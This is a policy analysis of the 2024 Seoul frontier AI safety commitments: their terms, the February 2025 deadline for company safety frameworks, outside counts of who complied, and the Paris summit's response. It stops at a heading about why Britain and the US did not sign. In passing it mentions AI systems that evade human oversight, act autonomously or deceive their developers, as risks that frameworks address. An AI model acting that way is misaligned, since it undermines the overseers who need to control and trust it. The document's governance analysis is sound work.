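# The Seoul AI safety commitments after the Paris summit: review, enforcement and what later summits did

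## What the companies promised in Seoul and who was to check it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. The frameworks were due before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025.

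The summit series had begun six months earlier at Bletchley Park in England. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, leaders of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that called on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing. Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit, a government body that tests models, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Seoul summit was smaller and partly online, and South Korea and the UK hosted it jointly.

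The UK government's press release of the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen companies. *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) also gives their home countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics came from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

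The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so if the deadline applied to these four companies, they had three days to meet it.

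### The eight paragraphs

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. Anyone can check some of the promises by reading what a company has written, but others concern what happens inside the company, where outsiders see little.

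In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments, again as appropriate. A company's staff know whether it carried out an assessment. Outsiders can compare a model's release date with the date of any test results the company published, and an outside tester such as AISI knows whether it had access before release.

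Paragraph II concerns thresholds, the levels of risk that a company regards as intolerable unless it mitigates them. Companies must set out their thresholds, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. Any reader of a framework can see whether it contains these things. The companies also promise to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and to monitor how close it has come. Only the company, or a tester with enough time and access to the model, can confirm that this has been done. One of the definitions states that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who would assess this. The commitments do not define "severe risk", though ministers gave examples in a separate statement the next day: help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight.

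Under paragraph III, a company promises to explain how it will identify and apply mitigations, including security controls to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model) from theft. Readers can find this explanation in the company's framework, but only the company's security staff and any auditor it lets in can check whether the controls exist and work.

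Paragraph IV contains the promise that drew the headlines. Companies promise to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In the extreme case they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company therefore judges for itself whether it may proceed. If it releases a model and declares the remaining risk acceptable, an outsider can dispute the judgment but can hardly prove a breach without internal documents or a whistleblower. The public may also never learn about a model that a company abandons.

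In paragraph V the companies promise to keep investing in risk assessment and mitigation. The paragraph sets no amount or baseline, so even someone with a company's accounts would struggle to tell when it had broken the promise. Published research gives a partial indication of whether a company is still investing. In paragraph VI the companies undertake to adhere to paragraphs I to V through internal accountability and governance arrangements, with assigned roles and sufficient resources. Boards, managers and employees hold the evidence of whether these arrangements work. A published organisation chart will not show whether the person assigned a role has the authority to delay a launch.

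Paragraph VII commits companies to public transparency about all of this, with an exception. A company may hold back information that "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information", provided the harm would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Here too the company decides, and readers cannot tell whether the exception applied without knowing what was withheld. Companies should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". The text does not name an appointed body. The sixteen original signatories had six home governments. Britain was not one of them, although it had the most developed testing institute and had co-written the announcement.

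Paragraph VIII is the easiest to verify and requires the least. Companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether the companies follow them. A company can therefore keep the promise by stating that no outsiders take part.

In the preamble, the companies also affirm a list of good practices, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. The list sets no deadline or measure for any of them. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it has no frontier models and that most of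 the paragraphs do not yet apply to it.

### One date and no reviewer

The companies' only commitment with a deadline is to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The preamble presents publication as the way for companies "to demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, but a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do.

Companies can also change the content of their frameworks. The signatories' approaches to the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future", in which case "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company may raise a threshold or drop a test and still comply, as long as it discloses the change and gives a reason. The clause is reasonable because the science of testing AI models was young and a rule fixed in May 2024 might have become outdated. But it lets companies loosen their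 frameworks as well as tighten them, and nobody outside the company has to accept the reason.

The text also omits a reporting format, by choice, so two companies can describe their practices in ways a reader cannot compare. MLex reported that on the day the four newcomers joined, the OECD launched a tool for developers to report their safety efforts under a different voluntary code, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and that several Seoul signatories backed the tool.

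The commitments set no consequences for companies that break them. In the leaders' declaration, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Diplomats use that verb to acknowledge something without endorsing it. The ministers' statement the next day went a little further. In it, 27 countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" and promised to work on thresholds of their own. China signed neither document, although the Chinese company Zhipu had made the commitments.

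A mechanism for holding companies to a text like this could do four different things:

- count the frameworks, to see who has published one and who has not;
- judge their quality, to see whether a company that followed its framework to the letter would keep risks low;
- check whether companies follow them;
- punish a breach.

In this report, review means counting, judging or checking by someone outside the company. Enforcement means a punishment for breaking a promise, imposed by a body entitled to do so. Bad publicity is a consequence, but press criticism does not count as enforcement because newspapers are not entitled to punish companies.

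*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two kinds of review. An adequacy review assesses whether a framework and its implementation are good enough, while a compliance review assesses only whether the company does what its framework says. A company can pass one and fail the other. It might easily comply with a lax framework, or publish a strict one and not follow it.

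Each task also needs different resources. Counting frameworks takes only a list of signatories and a calendar, once someone has decided what qualifies as a framework. Judging quality takes expertise and a standard, and paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul text supply a rough one. Checking compliance takes access to records and staff. Homewood and colleagues point to an information gap between the people who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, governments, rival developers and often the company's own board. In paragraph VIII, companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would be involved in checking compliance. Enforcement takes legal authority or a contract, and the Seoul text provided neither.

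Two later assessments suggest that the gap did not close by itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades several governance regimes and rates AI developers' voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul, as "failing" for accountability because companies report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is milder, describing outside assessments of compliance as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent and public information is scarce, and partly because no standardised external audits exist. The milder account is more useful because it separates the newness of the frameworks, which may matter less with time, from the lack of audits, which somebody would have to fix.

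Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a fixed reviewer, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would grow out of the summits and the network of safety institutes and eventually monitor compliance. Countries that did not join could lose access to advanced chips. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, so his proposal is better evidence of how far Seoul was from enforcement than of what its hosts could have agreed in two days.

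### The commitments as a diffusion channel

The Seoul commitments, then, are weak as a contract, but they look better as a way for practices to spread from developers that already follow them to developers that do not.

A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a user build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written frameworks that tied such tests to release decisions, and the Seoul text drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). These three developers had long employed or worked alongside AI safety researchers. Several other signatories, such as Samsung, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute, had few ties to that community and little reason to encounter its ideas in their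 ordinary business.

A company cannot say how close its model is to a threshold without measuring something, so a signatory that took paragraph II of the pledge seriously had to build tests or pay someone to run them. OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, described the purpose similarly when she told the UK government that the commitments would promote "broader implementation" of practices like her company's own framework.

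There is some evidence that the idea spread. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, keeps an index called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists frameworks from Naver, G42 and Cohere alongside those of the three originators. G42 also committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews. At the time, Homewood and colleagues could name only one other company, Anthropic, that had done so. But a published framework is weaker evidence than a working test programme, and some of these companies might have published theirs without Seoul.

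The channel also had limits. It provided no template, no common test and no training for companies that had never run one. Ministers said their safety institutes planned to share evaluation datasets and best practices "as appropriate", but that was a plan among governments. The channel covered only companies that chose to sign. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model lowered NVIDIA's market value shortly before the Paris summit, was not among the twenty signatories.

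### Why pledges and not rules

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the magazine asked the British technology ministry in May 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble with an earlier promise. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let AISI test their models before release, but according to Politico, three of them had not yet provided access by late April. A ministry spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", called them a historic first, and said they set a precedent for global standards by including companies from the US, Europe, the Emirates and China. The spokesperson gave no date for mandatory rules and did not mention the missing access.

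Ministers gave fuller reasons elsewhere, including the speed of AI development. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said in an interview that legislation must come at the right time and not be out of date when it appears (Landi, 2024, *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says*). She said the government first needed a grip on the risks, which the summits would help it get. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had similarly asked before Bletchley how one could write sensible laws for something "that we don't yet fully understand", according to Ritchie and colleagues. Outside experts shared part of this worry. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, told reporters in Seoul that regulators' difficulty in keeping up with AI was "a really, really big problem" (Taipei Times, 2024).

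The British government's main argument for the commitments was their breadth. Sunak called it "a world first" for so many companies from so many places to make the same commitments. No parliament could have bound companies in six countries, and a treaty would have taken years.

The third argument was that the commitments left room to experiment. Nobody knew in 2024 where a threshold for biological risk should be or which test would show that a model had crossed it, and sixteen companies trying different answers might learn faster than one regulator imposing a guess. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Several supporters saw them as groundwork for law. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio, who led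 the scientific report that accompanied the summits, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to follow.

*Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’ to prevent Terminator-style* (Sloan, 2024) noted that the Seoul agreement had no legal weight, set no specific thresholds and did not bind companies that had not signed it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he saw no mention of consequences. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that companies were deciding for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. Sunak had made a similar complaint about AI developers seven months earlier: "we should not rely on them marking their own homework".

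The arguments for pledges are reasonable and explain why the hosts did not wait for a statute, but they do not explain as well why the hosts named no reviewer. A government can ask an institute to read sixteen documents and publish its opinion without passing a law, and a common template would have left companies free to choose their own thresholds. Perhaps fewer companies would have signed if there had been a named reviewer, especially those whose home governments would have disliked a foreign inspector. If so, the hosts gave up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments in order to get more signatures, weeks after reports that the Bletchley testing promise was not being met.

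## The February 2025 deadline and the outside counts

The Seoul commitments were due on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the UK government's press release had requested new ones only from companies that "have not done so already". The other thirteen original signatories had almost nine months to publish theirs. After the Seoul summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, noted in its *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks that only a handful of firms had published one.

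### When the frameworks appeared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by March 2025 and lists them in what looks like order of publication. Anthropic's, from September 2023, comes first, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a second version from October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow, then Magic and Naver, which both published in 2024. Magic published its framework before joining the Seoul commitments.

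The next six came out within little more than a week. In the week before the summit, Meta published its framework and Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework. The download address of G42's framework contains a number that gives 6 February if read as a computer timestamp. Amazon's file name includes "2-7-final-2-9", which in American notation suggests that staff finished the text on 7 February and made small changes on the 9th. Cohere's file name gives only the month, but METR lists Cohere and Microsoft between G42 and Amazon, so those two probably published between the 6th and the 10th. The file name of xAI (2025), a draft, contains the date of the deadline.

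By this count, four of the original sixteen signatories had a framework at the end of January 2025, and ten had one when the Paris summit opened. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) provides a rough check, counting at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks, with over half of the frameworks dating from 2025.

The bunching of publication dates is good evidence that Seoul had an effect. An American social media company, an Emirati technology group and a Canadian supplier of AI to businesses had no obvious common reason to publish in the same week except the deadline. It is weaker evidence of what the companies were doing in practice, since a publication date doesn't show whether a test programme exists.

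### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, was the first outside group to assess the results. It put its Seoul Commitment Tracker online on the day of the deadline and announced the findings in a press release nine days later (The Midas Project, 2025). The tracker covered the sixteen original signatories and left out the four that had joined on 7 February.

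In its tracker, the Midas Project assessed whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of its promise. It also gave each company's policy a letter grade for the text and, where evidence existed, for how the company had carried it out.

Ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every component. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, divides the tracker's results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

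So a company could do everything the Seoul text asked and still get a mediocre mark. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that describes its threshold too loosely has still published one, as paragraph II requires, but nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The Midas Project did credit OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers safety researchers had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

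The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view. That caution applies more to the grades than to the count, since whether Mistral had published a framework is a matter of fact, while the choice between a C and a D depends on how the grader weighs the framework's parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which later scored twelve frameworks, has the same problem. The tracker's author concluded that both compliance and quality were much worse than hoped. The author also saw little sign of the race to the top that many people had expected the frameworks to set off, with companies competing on safety to win staff and public trust.

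### Sixteen companies and two counts

METR kept a simpler index, in which it also named the signatories without a framework and stated that inclusion was not an endorsement. Soon after the deadline, the index listed eleven frameworks and seven signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung were in neither group. By its March report, METR had added NVIDIA's framework, bringing the total to twelve. The total was still twelve in December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

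A comparison with the tracker has to leave out Magic, NVIDIA, MiniMax and 01.AI because they joined late. Of the original sixteen companies, ten had a framework on METR's list, four had none, and two had published something that might not count as one. The Midas Project, however, found that only six had fully complied.

METR's March report helps to explain the gap, because METR also checked each framework for nine elements:

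- capability thresholds;
- security for model weights;
- safeguards on deployment;
- conditions for halting deployment;
- conditions for halting development;
- tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities;
- a schedule for testing;
- arrangements for accountability;
- a procedure for updates.

The table below adds up the elements for each company.

| Company | First framework | Elements METR found, of nine | The Midas Project's result |
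|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | B-, probably complete |
| OpenAI | before Seoul | 9 | probably complete |
| Google | before Seoul | 9 | probably complete |
| G42 | about 6 February 2025 | 9 | probably complete |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 | probably complete |
| Amazon | about 9 February 2025 | 8 | probably complete |
| Meta | early February 2025 | 8 | incomplete |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | probably incomplete |
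| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 5 | incomplete |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 3 | probably incomplete |
| IBM | summary of existing practices | not assessed | probably F |
| Samsung | framework for on-device AI | not assessed | probably F |
| Mistral AI | none | not assessed | incomplete, probably F |
| Inflection AI | none | not assessed | probably F |
| Technology Innovation Institute | none | not assessed | probably F |
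| Zhipu | none | not assessed | probably F |

The Midas Project's press release named Anthropic as the top scorer and Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that fell short. The other entries in the last column are inferred from the totals. Six companies had no framework on METR's list, and six received an F, so these are very likely the same six. That leaves four companies that had published a framework but only partly complied. Two of them are Meta and xAI, and the best candidates for the other two are Naver and Cohere, whose frameworks contain the fewest of METR's elements.

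xAI's document was a draft, and its authors presented it as one. xAI called it a "first draft iteration" that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. On 10 February, then, the framework applied to no model that xAI had released or was building. The text also described thresholds and benchmarks that "could be used" to manage risk, which is some way from a promise to use them. METR found no conditions in it for halting either deployment or development, the subject of paragraph IV of the Seoul text. METR listed the document with the word "draft" beside it, and The Midas Project did not accept it as fulfilment. Both decisions are defensible. xAI had published something by the deadline, but it had not yet bound itself to anything.

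Naver and Cohere had finished frameworks, but neither included capability thresholds. Naver's covers loss of control and misuse, such as biochemical weapons, and includes a testing schedule, but it does not define what result would be too dangerous. According to METR, Cohere's framework concentrates on its business customers and covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegally discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These harms are serious and relevant to a supplier of business software, but most have little to do with the catastrophic risks that the other frameworks address.

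It was unclear whether the documents from IBM and Samsung counted as safety frameworks. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR left both documents off its list, but in March it described them as similar documents published in response to Seoul. Either company could also have relied on the Seoul text's narrow definition of frontier AI.

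Meta is the hardest case to explain. METR found thresholds, conditions for halting and most other elements in its framework, and only a schedule for testing was missing. Meta also promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets the company decide how much to spend on protecting them. But Google DeepMind's framework also has an escape clause, under which its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. If Google was among the six that fully complied, Meta's clause can hardly be the whole reason for its result. Amazon could also be in the wrong row of the table, since METR found no conditions for halting development in its framework.

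The count therefore ranges from six to twelve of the original sixteen signatories, depending on the standard. Only six qualify if every component is required. The total reaches twelve if any document written in response to Seoul counts, which adds IBM and Samsung to METR's ten. With no reviewer to rule on doubtful cases, no signatory had to accept either figure. METR's ten is the most useful count of companies that had simply published a document about severe risks by a given date.

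Capability thresholds are a better guide than the ten to whether dangerous capability testing was spreading to new developers, since applying a threshold requires tests. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no framework before Seoul, five had written capability thresholds by March 2025: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All except xAI also said that they would test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. Testing had therefore spread, at least on paper, mostly to large or well-funded companies that already had the staff to do it.

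The written frameworks may not reflect what companies do in practice. METR found security for model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, more often than it found thresholds. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments, in which they did worst on security for model weights.

### What the British government did instead of a count

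No government is known to have published a list of the companies that met the deadline. The change log of the UK government's page for the commitments has no entries about frameworks. The French hosts did not ask the companies for an account in Paris either. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the summit programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks.

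British officials had put more effort into helping companies write the documents. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, a press release of 19 September 2024, announced a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November for signatories and researchers. AISI ran it with the Centre for the Governance of AI. It was an invitation-only event for about a hundred people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, which reprints the call for submissions.

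The call invited signatories to present their current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, for feedback. Its questions included who should set thresholds, how anyone could tell whether a threshold was adequate, and what would help companies that had no framework yet, so AISI knew that some signatories were struggling or had not begun. The conference offered the practical help that the Seoul text had left out. Six companies published their first frameworks within twelve weeks of the conference. Some of these may well have been discussed there as drafts, though nothing on record ties a particular framework to the meeting. The organisers gave themselves no role in checking the results.

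In the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer of 15 January, the technology ministry repeated its plan for binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". These would build on the voluntary commitments from Seoul and Bletchley. The answer did not mention the February deadline, which was less than four weeks away.

Five days before the deadline, three AISI researchers submitted a 38-page paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). It summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought about writing an effective framework, and described emerging practices in risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The researchers intended it as an overview and a starting point for discussion, not an assessment of the signatories. A company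 finishing its framework that week could have made little use of it, but one that had missed the deadline could have used it as a guide.

The closest thing to an official count is half a sentence in an AISI blog post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, apparently published before the institute changed its name on 14 February. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that "over 11 frameworks have now been released, and counting", which roughly matches METR's figure. The post called frameworks standard practice among frontier developers, but it did not list the companies that had published them or mention the signatories that had not. AISI might have lost some goodwill by naming them, because it depended on several of the same companies for voluntary access to their models.

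Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary question of 2 July about what the technology secretary was doing to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in his department, answered five days later: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the AI Security Institute was talking to all major developers about putting their frameworks into practice. She did not mention monitoring, a deadline for companies that were late, or consequences for those that never published a framework.

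Two other questions concerned Google. In Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a member asked whether the secretary would talk to the company about its compliance. In a second exchange, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a member asked what assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Clark began both answers with the same sentence about expectations. She welcomed Google's recent framework, which gave priority to the risk of deception by AI models, and its plans to publish safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. She did not assess whether Google had complied.

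Talks with "all major developers" would also have missed many of the original signatories that had published nothing. These were mostly smaller companies such as Inflection AI, or companies based in Abu Dhabi and Beijing, and the minister did not say in the answers whether anyone in the British government had contacted them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had frameworks and were already dealing with the institute.

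## What the Paris summit did with the Seoul commitments

France inherited two unfinished commitments from Seoul. Companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks, and ten of the sixteen original signatories had done so by the time the AI Action Summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU had also agreed in Seoul to work on their own thresholds for when a model's risks become severe.

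Companies only had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, and the Seoul texts did not specify what the French hosts would do with them. Some people expected a discussion. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, told the UK government in May 2024 that he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Inflection still had no framework when the summit opened. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one of the original aims of the summit series was to give leading companies a venue to present and improve their frameworks. The Paris programme had no such session, and Campos and Touzet complained about this at the time.

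### The governments' thresholds

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers made a cautious promise to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more firmly as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said companies would set limits beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

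Thresholds agreed among 27 governments would have filled a gap in the Seoul commitments by giving readers a standard for judging a company's own threshold. Without that standard, a reader who finds a company's threshold too lax can offer only an opinion. The ministers had listed factors to consider in setting shared thresholds, including a model's capabilities and propensities, how well its safeguards withstand attack, its foreseeable misuses and how widely people would use it.

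The nearest thing to a follow-up came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. It announced a consultation, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, with a deadline of 10 September 2024, which it later extended to 1 October. Alongside the consultation, the OECD and researchers in Oxford invited 379 experts to take a survey, and 166 took part. The researchers presented preliminary results to the OECD's expert group on AI futures before the summit, according to an OECD meeting summary (2025).

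Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published the full results in August 2025. They distinguished several kinds of threshold:

- a risk threshold, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity;
- a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do and which mitigations would be adequate;
- a red line, which is a capability so dangerous that no mitigation would make it acceptable;
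- a training compute threshold, which concerns the amount of computation used to train a model.

The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they expected companies to disclose any breach publicly. The Seoul commitments fall short on nearly all of this. The experts also worried that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold.

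The survey participants disagreed about the details a government would need to write a rule. Some liked thresholds based on training compute because compute is easy to measure, while others thought developers could game them. Participants did not reach a consensus on how to justify a particular threshold or how many tiers to have. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that this may have made participants more likely to accept them.

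A two-hour session on thresholds took place at an engineering school in Palaiseau, outside Paris, on the morning of 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The agenda, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), describes it as an official side event that the OECD and AISI organised together. The speakers included a nuclear safety expert, an aerospace engineer, an official from the EU's AI Office and AISI's chief technical officer, Jade Leung. Google DeepMind and Meta were the only Seoul signatories with speakers on the programme.

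OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, shows that the participants were far from proposing thresholds. Aviation regulators can require that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing be below one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways. One participant objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

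Inferring risk from capability was also difficult. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but the test does not measure how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. Estimating that requires working out how the harm would come about, and developers did this differently. The participants observed, however, that most companies set thresholds for the same three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

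The account ends with open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?", and an email address at the British technology ministry for anyone working on them. Six months later, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". The ministers' ambition led to a useful survey and a panel discussion, but neither the account of the session nor the summit's final statement contains a proposal from the 27 countries. The subject is hard and nine months was not long, but the governments could have set a new date or reported that they had not finished.

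### The text of the statement

The summit's outcome document is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Élysée, the French president's office, released it on 11 February. The statement has six priorities, in this order:

1. making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
2. ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
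3. helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
4. encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets;
5. making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
6. reinforcing international cooperation on governance.

The second priority lists safety as one of seven qualities. The actions that follow have little to do with severe risks. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

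The Seoul commitments come up only in the fifth of the summit statement's six paragraphs, where the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The sentence does not name the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and could equally refer to the testing promises that companies made at Bletchley. The statement contains no requests to the companies and does not mention safety frameworks, thresholds or the deadline that fell on the summit's opening day. The only risks it names are those to "information integrity".

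Leaders in Seoul had also used the verb "note". That was understandable in May 2024, since the companies had only just made their promises and governments had nothing to assess. By February 2025 most of the original signatories had published something, so governments could have welcomed the existing frameworks or asked for the missing ones.

The drafters seem to have settled the wording on voluntary commitments before they could know the result. On 7 February, officials at the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated a draft to member states that already contained the final wording. Several companies published their frameworks around that date or in the days after.

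The number of countries that signed depends on the list. The Élysée's list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names only 57. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 states, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) also gave 58 on the day of signing, 11 February. A day later, the Algerian broadcaster AL24 News cited the Élysée for a count of 61 in *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). The figure of 58 is safer because it is based on a list of names.

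Of the 27 countries that had promised to work on thresholds, 21 signed in Paris. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US did not. China signed, although it had joined neither of the government declarations in Seoul. The organisations on the Élysée's list include no Seoul signatory. The only AI company among them is Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

### Adoption and investment

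The change of direction began before the Paris summit in February 2025. Bletchley had hosted an "AI Safety Summit", but the Seoul documents of May 2024 already used the name "AI Action Summit" for the French meeting. The new name showed that the hosts had something broader in mind.

The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the Paris summit: wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The five themes were public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. The ministry's page also advertises France's 600 AI start-ups and a business day for companies and investors.

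The biggest announcements were about investment. President Emmanuel Macron presented plans for €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, according to The Brussels Times. The EU announced a €200 billion plan, named as InvestAI in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*, with €150 billion to come from large companies. These sums dominated the hosts' message, although they do not appear in the summit statement and a government can both invest in AI and check its risks. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis from a research group at the Atlantic Council, called the emphasis on competition and growth a significant change in AI policymaking.

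US Vice-President JD Vance went further than the hosts. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the assembled leaders (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). His subject was "AI opportunity", and he said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to The Washington Times (2025), he said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry.

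Vance added that his position did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). He was mainly attacking European regulation, and the Seoul commitments are not regulation. Even so, nine of the sixteen original signatories were American, and their government had just told the summit that it had not come to discuss safety.

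### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

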